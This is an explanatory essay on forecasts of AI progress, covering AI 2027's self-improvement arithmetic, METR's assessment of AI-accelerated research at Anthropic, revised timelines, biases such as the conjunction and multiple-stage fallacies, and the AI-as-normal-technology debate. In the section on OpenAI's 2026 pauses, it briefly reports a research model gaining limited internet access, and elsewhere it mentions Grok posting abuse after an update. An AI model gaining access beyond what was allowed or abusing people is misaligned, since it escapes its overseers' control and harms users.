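The first step takes 4 × (0.2 − 0.04) / 1.61, or about 0.4 years. All three steps together take less than eleven months instead of 124 years. This is how *AI 2027* gets from automated coding to superintelligence within a year through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI.

Most of that compression depends on the later multipliers. If research speed stayed at five times normal throughout, the 124 years would shrink only to about 25. When the scenario was published, nobody could check the multipliers of 25 or 250 against data, because no AI system was anywhere near those milestones. Nobody could check the estimate that people would need 100 years for the last step, either.

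### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By late 2026 there was some evidence about the bottom of this range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at one of the leading companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work for eleven weeks. They studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They did not try the unreleased models.

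METR relies on donations and does not accept payment for such work, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story. Anthropic did let METR use its models for free. One METR team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work.

The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The increase went from about 15 points a year to about 29, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

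The interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The estimate also depends on METR's assumption about how the difficulty of the test questions was distributed. Other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

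METR also used evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. METR may therefore have had better reasons for its estimate than it could publish, but outside researchers can check only the weaker part of the case.

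A faster rise in scores could have several causes. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. METR called this estimate a guess, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

Forecasts depend on what caused the speedup. If AI sped up the research, better AI should speed it up further. If Anthropic instead got a one-time benefit from a new training method, its models might keep improving at the new pace, but no faster.

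The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues for the second explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's scores show a similar change about a year later. Perhaps both companies gained from large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic adopted it later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the first half of this account. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and linked it to reasoning models. But similar changes in the two companies' scores could still have different causes, and METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not.

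Critics also disagree about the shape of the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could suggest one large jump, with the release of Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace, but he argues that Anthropic's newer internal models rule that out. Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that the data also fit a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, which would still be a lasting acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's.

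### Cotra's extrapolation

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra uses the assessment to work out how much AI must be helping individual researchers, reasoning backwards from a doubling of overall progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

AI companies make their models more capable by using more computing power and finding better algorithms. Computing power has not been growing faster, so the whole speed-up must come from algorithms improving faster. Cotra estimates that they would have to improve roughly two to three times as fast as before.

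Researchers' labour is in turn only one of the things that produce better algorithms, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple formula in which the two matter equally:

rate of improvement = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments stays the same, raising this rate two- to threefold takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. A multiplier of ten means researchers do ten days' work each day. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about twelve times as fast.

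The match is less impressive than it sounds, because METR treated the polls, in which staff voted with emoji, as very loose evidence, and Cotra says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower than ten. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, looked instead at how much code Anthropic's staff merged per day, which was eight times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had at least doubled researchers' effective output, provided that code quality had not changed. Some colleagues at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions.

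A high labour multiplier also does not necessarily mean that progress will soon get much faster. In Cotra's formula, the multiplier has to be high because extra labour achieves so little on its own. If labour mattered less than computing power for experiments, the same doubling would have required an even larger multiplier, and so would the next doubling.

Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A simplified example shows how much depends on whether it compounds. Suppose Anthropic now makes progress at twice the old pace, and the pace keeps rising, doubling with every further "old year" of progress (the amount it used to make in a year). The next old year of progress takes a little over four months, the one after that about two, and all the later ones together about two more. If the pace instead stays at twice the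 old one, every old year of progress takes six months. A single year of scores rising at roughly twice the old rate is compatible with both cases.

### How the authors' dates moved

After *AI 2027* came out, its forecasters first moved their dates later. By November 2025 Kokotajlo was saying "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. The following month the AI Futures Project published a new model with a milestone called the automated coder, which a company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. From August 2026 the table uses the superhuman AI researcher instead. That milestone is more demanding, so the later move towards earlier dates is larger than it looks.

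| Forecast published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Around the end of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the first move towards earlier dates to the group's switch to METR's revised time horizons, which have shorter doubling times, and to changes in some of its own judgements. Around the same time, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

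By August the group had lost some confidence in time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses". It was unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people strongly disagreed about whether the trend should accelerate. titotal had made similar criticisms a year earlier.

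The forecasters' new favourite method was to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assumed that uplift minus one, the extra work that AI makes possible, doubles at regular intervals. For example, if engineers are now twice as fast with AI, the extra is 1. If an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 17, the extra must reach 16, which takes four doublings, or two years if it doubles every six months. This method replaces one uncertain threshold with another, although an engineer's speed is at least closer to what the forecasters want to predict than the length of a benchmark task is.

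METR's assessment then led them to move their dates much further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, they estimated that AI was making progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. This roughly matches METR's figures, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. The update put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI would be able to do all white-collar work, whether or not it had been adopted for that work.

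Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November 2026 at less than 4%. They considered several explanations for the miss but reached no firm conclusion. They then kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November, and the median date for the superhuman researcher became February 2027. This is a legitimate way to update a model, but it relies on the small share of simulated futures that happened to fit, and the forecasters did not yet know why the rest had failed. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later.

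Several simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. One continued the recent rate of progress in a straight line, another extended what Anthropic's staff said about their own productivity, and a third used Anthropic's data on how many research tasks AI could do by itself. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the data were independent, because much of the data came from the same company over the same short period. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or if its scores rose for another reason, several of the methods will be wrong at once.

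Outsiders can check the rise in test scores better than any other part of the forecast, but estimates of its acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR made an informed guess about how much of that acceleration AI caused. Forecasters also have to judge what happens when AI takes over the parts of research that people still do. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it might soon. A speed-up of 1.7 times is well below the multiplier of 5 at which the takeoff model starts, and nobody has yet observed any of the model's later steps.

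## Why can a detailed forecast seem complete when it leaves out what slows things down?

People judge a forecast mainly by the steps it lists and barely notice missing steps. They also tend to find an outcome more likely when someone explains how it could happen, although every added detail is one more thing that could turn out wrong. Both errors can make a step-by-step forecast seem more certain than it is, whether it predicts rapid or slow AI progress.

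### The car that would not start

The best-known evidence about missing steps is an experiment on car trouble. In *Fault Trees*, first published in 1978, the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed college students a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. It had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh labelled "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

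Some students saw a shorter diagram, without the branches for the starting system, ignition and mischief. Students with the full diagram had attributed 39% of failures to those three branches and about 8% to "all other problems", so those with the shorter one should have put about 47% under "all other problems". They put only 14% there (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980, *Facts vs. Fears*). They assigned most of the failures from the missing branches to the branches they could see. The battery's share, for instance, rose from 26% to 43%.

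The researchers repeated the test on professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience. The mechanics put 22% of failures under "all other problems" when they should have put 44%. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing failures to "all other problems" and the students moved only 16%. Expertise helped, but the mechanics still overlooked more than half of what was missing.

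In a second study, leaving some causes of failure out of the diagram lowered people's estimates of the overall chance that a car would fail to start. This result matters most for forecasting.

People may miss what a diagram leaves out partly because they reasonably trust that whoever drew it included the important branches. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested that explanation against two others, that people can't think of the missing causes and that they are unsure which branch a cause belongs to. A reader who trusts a forecast to be complete is no safer than one who can't think of the missing causes, because the forecaster may have overlooked them too.

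### Why a description changes the probability

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argue that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, s, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

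s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Splitting a description into its parts, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, usually increases the total support people give it. Suppose a reader gives 6 units of support to "AI will automate coding by 2028" and 2 to "something will delay it". The reader's probability for 2028 is 6/8, or 75%. Then someone mentions chip shortages, a lack of training data and new regulation. If the reader gives 1 unit to each of these and 1 to "some other delay", the support for a delay doubles to 4 and the probability for 2028 falls to 60%, even though the reader has learned nothing new about chips, data or regulation.

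Doctors make the same error. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions. The doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%, but those with the long list gave the three added conditions and "none of the above" a total of 69%. Naming more conditions also lowered the probability doctors gave gastroenteritis from 31% to 16%.

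This experiment shows that at least one group was wrong, but not which one. In a second experiment, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv considered a man who had just had a heart attack, and each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The four average estimates should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 164%, and all four were higher than the rates in the medical literature. Naming a possibility can therefore make people overestimate it, so a longer list isn't always better. A forecaster who lists ways AI could be delayed may correct an oversight or start to overestimate the chance of delay.

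### How a good story raises the odds

Detailed forecasts also explain what will cause each event, which can make the events seem more likely. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, about the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend relations.

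An invasion and a suspension together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone. Yet the forecasters' average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both, more than three times as high. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.) The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension. Students made the same mistake when they gave a 2.2% chance to a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, but 3.1% to such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

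Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to ask how likely the effect would be if the cause happened, and that this higher probability raises their estimate of both happening. If Soviet troops had entered Poland, a diplomatic break might well have followed. A reader of *AI 2027* can make the same mistake by asking whether superintelligence would follow if AI automated research, but not how likely that automation is.

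People make this error much less often when they estimate numbers of cases instead of percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. The second group can't be larger, because everyone in it is also in the first, but 65% of students gave it a higher figure. When the question asked how many of 100 men were in each group, only 25% made the error. That fell to 11% when students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. A forecaster can use the same method by imagining 100 possible futures and estimating how many include each step.

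Philip Tetlock found that scenarios could mislead political experts too. According to LeCompte's review of Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, imagining a scenario made people think it more likely. The effect was stronger for experts than for educated non-specialists, and stronger for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same. More detail strengthened the effect, and the probabilities people gave rival scenarios could add up to well over 100%. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were the most affected. There was limited evidence that imagining scenarios made their forecasts less accurate.

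Scenarios can still be useful. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but that relying mainly on them to estimate probabilities could be highly misleading. The dates in *AI 2027* came from separate models, so the conjunction fallacy is probably a bigger danger for its readers than for its forecasters. Yudkowsky warned of this danger years earlier in *Burdensome Details*, where he imagines futurists persuading people of far too much with plausible, detailed histories of the future.

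### What missing steps do to a forecast

The arithmetic of a long chain is unforgiving. If a forecast requires five things to happen, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%

Each step seems likely, so a reader who checks the steps one at a time may accept a forecast with a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

Missing steps can also make a forecast date too early even when the outcome is certain. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to transform medicine in five years but leaves out clinical trials, approval and staff training. Each independently has an even chance of adding two years. On average they add 3 × ½ × 2 = 3 years, so the average date is eight years away. The five-year forecast is right only if none of them causes a delay, and the chance of that is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight.

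| Total delay | Chance |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 8 |
| 2 years | 3 in 8 |
| 4 years | 3 in 8 |
| 6 years | 1 in 8 |

This assumes that the stages come one after another and their delays are independent. If the stages could run side by side, as the trial stages did for Covid-19 vaccines, the total delay would be at most two years and would average 1.75 years. If a single cause made either all three stages slow or none of them, the average delay would still be three years, but the forecast would have an even chance of being exactly right.

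A forecaster can leave out every delay without making an obvious mistake about any of them. In the earlier example of twenty unlikely mishaps, the single most likely story contains none, and including any particular one would seem arbitrary, yet at least one will probably happen. A scenario that describes the most probable event at every step will therefore tend to finish earlier than a typical real project.

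### Radiologists, ten years on

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten, and both periods have now passed.

Hospitals still needed radiologists. The Mayo Clinic had 55% more of them in 2025 than in 2016 (Steve Lohr, *New York Times*, 2025). American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places for new radiologists in 2025 (Deena Mousa, *Works in Progress*, 2025). Radiologists' average income was about $520,000, roughly 48% higher than in 2015.

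Hinton's argument considered only how accurately a computer could read an image, and Mousa describes several obstacles it left out. In one study, radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading images and the rest on work such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. Most AI tools looked for one or a few conditions in one kind of scan, so a hospital would need dozens to cover a radiologist's ordinary work. The tools often did worse on scans from hospitals that had not supplied their training data. Regulators and insurers were much more cautious about software that worked without a doctor than about software that helped one. Faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans, which creates more work for radiologists.

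AI has nevertheless become good at some of the work. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women, in which radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. The AI group had no more false alarms, and earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the work of reading scans by 44%.

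Much of that saving came from letting one radiologist read the low-risk scans, where Swedish practice had required two. A radiologist still looked at every scan in the trial. In the United States one radiologist usually reads a mammogram already, so the same software would save less labour there. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only the analysis of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That fairly describes his forecast about image reading, but his advice to stop training radiologists applied to the whole job, and following it would have made a shortage worse.

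This is only one case, and it is famous because it went wrong, so it doesn't show that forecasts of automation usually fail. A system that could talk to patients, plan scans and read every kind of image would remove several of the obstacles at once, and general-purpose models are much closer to that than the narrow tools of 2016 were.

### What does *AI 2027* leave out?

*AI 2027* covers many more obstacles than Hinton did. The table checks the scenario and its published calculations against eight drag factors, which are things that could delay the next capability or its effects. "Modelled" means the forecasters estimated how much the factor would limit progress. "Mentioned" means the factor appears but has little or no influence on the dates.

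| Drag factor | What it mainly delays | Treatment in *AI 2027* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Capability | A separate forecast projects chip production and each company's share | Modelled |
| Electric power | Capability | The forecasters calculate how much the chips need, but shortages do not hold OpenBrain back | Mentioned |
| Experiment time | Capability | It limits how much AI labour speeds up research | Modelled |
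| Training data | Capability | OpenBrain generates data and pays people to record themselves doing long tasks | Mentioned |
| Physical trials | Effects | Robots and new medicines arrive after superintelligence, where the published models stop | Mentioned |
| Regulation | Effects | Governments create special zones that free robot factories from most rules | Mentioned |
| Public opposition | Both | Ten thousand people protest in Washington, and OpenBrain carries on | Mentioned |
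| Deliberate pauses | Both | One of two endings has a slowdown, starting in late 2027 | Mentioned; absent before then |

All eight appear in some form, so it would be unfair to say the forecasters never thought of them. The two they modelled, chips and experiment time, are also probably the most important for the speed of AI research itself. For example, OpenBrain at one point has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed, but its algorithms improve only about four times as fast, because other things besides coding limit research.

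Mentioning an obstacle can mislead readers more than leaving it out, though. The protest in *AI 2027* achieves nothing, but readers who come across it may feel that the story has dealt with public opposition. The scenario also treats AI's effects much less thoroughly than its capabilities. Its models stop at superintelligence, so they don't estimate how long it takes to test a medicine, license a factory or persuade a hospital to change. The scenario assumes that superintelligence would get through these obstacles quickly, which could happen, but the calculations do not support it.

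The timelines model did include an allowance for difficulties that the forecasters had not listed separately. This allowance corresponds to the "all other problems" branch on the car diagram, which the experiments suggest people usually make too small. The model's wide range of dates also leaves room for many delays. But readers remember the story, in which almost everything happens on time.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

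Deliberate pauses began to slow AI development in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would stop some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). After a research model later gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October (OpenAI, 2026, *Managing frontier AI risk*).

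The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and the first affected only part of OpenAI's training, so they delayed the company by less than a month. That is a small error in a forecast whose range covers many years, and a pause at one company doesn't stop the others.

The rules OpenAI introduced could matter more than the days it lost. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a new model needs a review before the company's own staff can use it, then another before release. Recursive self-improvement depends on using each new model to help build the next. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 13 weeks and a review adds two weeks before anyone can use it. If work on the next model has to wait, each cycle takes about 15% longer. The delay is smaller if researchers can carry on with the old model in the meantime.

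Nobody writing in April 2025 could have predicted those two pauses in particular, but a forecaster could have guessed that some incident would make a leading company stop for a while. The forecast would have needed to allow a few weeks for this in 2026. A serious accident or an agreement between governments could cause a much longer pause, and 2026 provides almost no evidence about how likely that is.

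### When a list of hurdles misleads

Forecasters who learn to look for missing steps can easily go too far. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts how, in August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, or about a 2% chance of passing all six. By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets implied 75%.

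Yudkowsky named this error the multiple-stage fallacy. One cause is that people fail to imagine what they would have learned by the time they reached the later stages. Suppose a candidate must pass six stages to win a nomination. There is a 10% chance that he is much stronger than he looks and passes each stage 90% of the time. Otherwise he is weak and passes each stage 30% of the time. His chance of passing the first stage is 36%. Using 36% for all six stages gives a 0.2% chance of the nomination, but the correct answer is about 5%, because a candidate who keeps passing is probably strong. After he has passed four stages, there is a 90% chance that he is strong and a 74% chance that he will pass the other two.

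The example also shows that a low forecast at the start and a high one in March can both be right. *Multiple stage fallacy* likewise allows that Silver's low starting figure may not have been a mistake; the error was in the later stages.

A sceptic might list seven obstacles to rapid AI progress, give AI a 70% chance of getting past each, and conclude that the overall chance is only 8%. But if AI gets past the first four, that is evidence that the technology, the money and the political support are stronger than the sceptic thought, so its chance of getting past each of the others should be higher than 70%. The number of obstacles is also partly a choice. Five obstacles at 80% each give an overall chance of 33%, but if someone splits each in two and still gives every part 80%, the overall chance drops to 11%.

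Most of the drag factors in the table would also delay AI progress rather than stop it. A power shortage might cause a year's delay, and it makes sense to add that year to the forecast. But a sceptic who multiplies probabilities is treating the shortage as something that would end AI progress.

Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's model of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman defends listing stages in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replying that he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up. He argues that such a model makes people think through the steps and helps them avoid the planning fallacy. I think he is right that the steps are worth writing down. But the forecaster has to estimate each probability assuming that the earlier steps succeeded,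 and check that there is no way around a step before treating it as necessary.

There is often a way around. If AI could speed up research by three independent routes, each with a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 66%

Someone who examined only the most promising route would have estimated 30%. Companies trying to automate AI research do have several options, such as training on longer tasks, running many agents together or finding a better model design.

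A long list of routes to an outcome can mislead as easily as a long list of hurdles, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes. The routes may share an obstacle. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chip shortage blocks all three routes, and that each otherwise has an independent 60% chance of working. Each route then has a 30% chance overall. If the routes were fully independent, the chance that at least one works would be 66%, but the shared obstacle lowers it to 47%.

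### What accounts of slow change leave out

A forecast of slow change can also be incomplete, because factors that speed change up are as easy to overlook as factors that slow it down. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who expect AI to transform society have a heavy burden of argument. Those who expect slow change have a lighter one, but they still have to assume that nothing important will speed things up. Someone in 1905 could have correctly listed the obstacles to electrifying factories and still not foreseen how cheap power would become.

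For AI, the most important accelerant is AI itself. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) sympathises with sceptics about superintelligence but thinks they must account for evidence such as METR's assessment of Anthropic. Williams argues that the best sceptical arguments are about how fast and how far AI will go, not its direction. A forecaster who carefully listed AI's obstacles in 2025, but not its accelerants, would have missed the main reason the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward in November 2026.

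## Do the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies apply to AI?

Some of these obstacles apply to AI. An office can start using AI on the computers it already has, so it avoids the kind of rebuilding that slowed factories' switch to electricity. But the office still has to learn where it can trust AI, retrain its staff and change how it works. People disagree most about whether much more capable AI could remove the remaining obstacles by itself.

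In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each of the four stages from invention to diffusion has a speed limit, and they expect the whole process to take decades. Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

### Invention

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas limits the speed of invention. The field neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI, for decades. They point to an analysis of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble gaining recognition in fields that publish more papers. The number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, which could make the dominant designs harder to replace. They also expect that AI will need experiments on people to discover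 much in medicine or economics, and that societies will not let such experiments multiply quickly.

Alexander accepts that conformity could slow AI research, as it could any field, but sees no sign of this in the measurements. His main reply is that AI research happens inside a few companies, which do not have to wait for the technology to spread. They face little regulation, know how to use AI and can put a new model to work as soon as it is ready. Electrical companies, such as General Electric at Schenectady, were also early users of their own products, but electric motors did not automate the work of designing better ones.

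Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI developers already rely heavily on AI, so they expect its role in AI development to keep growing gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. Alexander agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but he points out that continuous change can still be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

Alexander has the stronger case about this stage. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, largely because of AI, at a time when most other firms had hardly reorganised around AI. It is less clear how much AI can learn inside a laboratory about work that happens elsewhere.

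### Products

AI can often do a task long before it does so reliably enough to sell. Few people would keep using a food delivery app that worked only 80% of the time, and improving reliability usually takes work specific to each product.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop. Better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data for the next version. This loop took two decades because safety limited how much each new version could drive. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many other products to need the same kind of practice. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, and privacy rules may stop a developer from pooling what its system learns in different workplaces.

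Alexander replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. On this view, the two decades reflect how many examples AI needed, and future systems may need far fewer to learn a job.

That would shorten the learning, but the developer would still have to prove that the product is safe. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this takes hundreds of millions of miles for driverless cars, and faster learning would not reduce that number. We let teenagers drive after a short test partly because we have a century of experience with teenage drivers.

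### Adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety is the main limit on AI adoption, at least where mistakes could do serious harm. Their example is a tool from the medical records company Epic that predicted which hospital patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected what doctors already suspected.

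They also reviewed about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about people, such as predicting who is likely to commit another crime. Most relied on simple methods that were decades old.

Alexander argues that this evidence comes from the most cautious users, and that the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool needs meetings, a contract, technical work and staff training, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says he enters his own treatment plans to check whether he has missed anything. He also doesn't think safety worries hold everyone back. After an update, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours, and millions of people kept using it.

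*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) cites a much lower figure from an American Medical Association survey. In 2024, about 12% of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Doctors also used AI for safer tasks, such as transcribing their notes. The two surveys evidently measured different things, and both are now old. But even if Alexander's figure is right, a doctor who asks for a second opinion still sees the same number of patients and carries the same legal responsibility.

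### Diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of slow diffusion is the electrification of factories. They also mention air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising it.

Alexander replies that AI is general enough, and similar enough to a person, to fit into work as people already do it. A lawyer can consult it as they would a paralegal, and a politician can consult it as they would a staff member. Anthropic similarly says that people can use AI by typing or speaking, without special training. But it also found that early use was concentrated in a few regions and kinds of task.

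The history of factories suggests that a technology can be easy to adopt without raising productivity much at first. Attaching a motor to the old shafts was easy, but the large gains came only when manufacturers rearranged the whole factory. Similarly, a law firm that uses AI as an extra paralegal has made the easy change but has not reorganized its work. Alexander's argument is therefore good evidence that adoption will be fast, but weaker evidence that productivity will rise soon after.

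He also argues that early use by AI companies, governments and armed forces matters more than use across the economy as a whole. In his view, superintelligent AI could then aid its own adoption, for instance by helping to persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. He concedes that industry faces more barriers, since firms may have to build robots and refit factories.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 post in their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their case for slow change is about jobs and productivity, and they rely on separate arguments about defence to deal with misuse.

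### Limits outside the AI system

When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, some concluded that AI was a normal technology after all. Narayanan and Kapoor rejected this inference in their guide, explaining that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. Many of the limits lie outside the AI system, such as liability law and the time it takes to finish a drug trial, and an AI does not change these by improving its own design.

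They add that AI often speeds up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, but not the slowest part. In some fields the gains may also cancel out. If both sides in a lawsuit can draft documents ten times as fast, they may produce more of them.

This position is coherent but hard to test. If rapid progress in AI does not count against it, and slow economic change counts in its favour, it could be held for decades with little risk of being refuted. The guide does name one development, recursive self-improvement, that would make the position more likely to be wrong.

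Outside limits also differ in how much AI could ease them. Capable AI could do most of the mental work of preparing an application to a regulator, planning a new workflow or writing training material. But waiting to see whether a patient's cancer returns takes years however clever the researchers are, and a vote in parliament depends on its members' consent. Money and urgency can remove some outside limits, as they did for Covid-19 vaccines, but not all of them.

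Some limits on AI exist because people want them. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay about the dispute, reduces Narayanan and Kapoor's case to a prediction that there is no fast path to AI so general and intelligent that it breaks the pattern of past technologies, and a choice by people to keep supervising AI even when it becomes tempting to stop. That choice could become harder to keep if a firm ignored the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, and took customers from more careful competitors.

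### What the two teams agree on

In November 2025, members of both teams published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), in the magazine *Asterisk*. They wrote it after a workshop where some of them had tried and failed to find strong disagreements about the near future.

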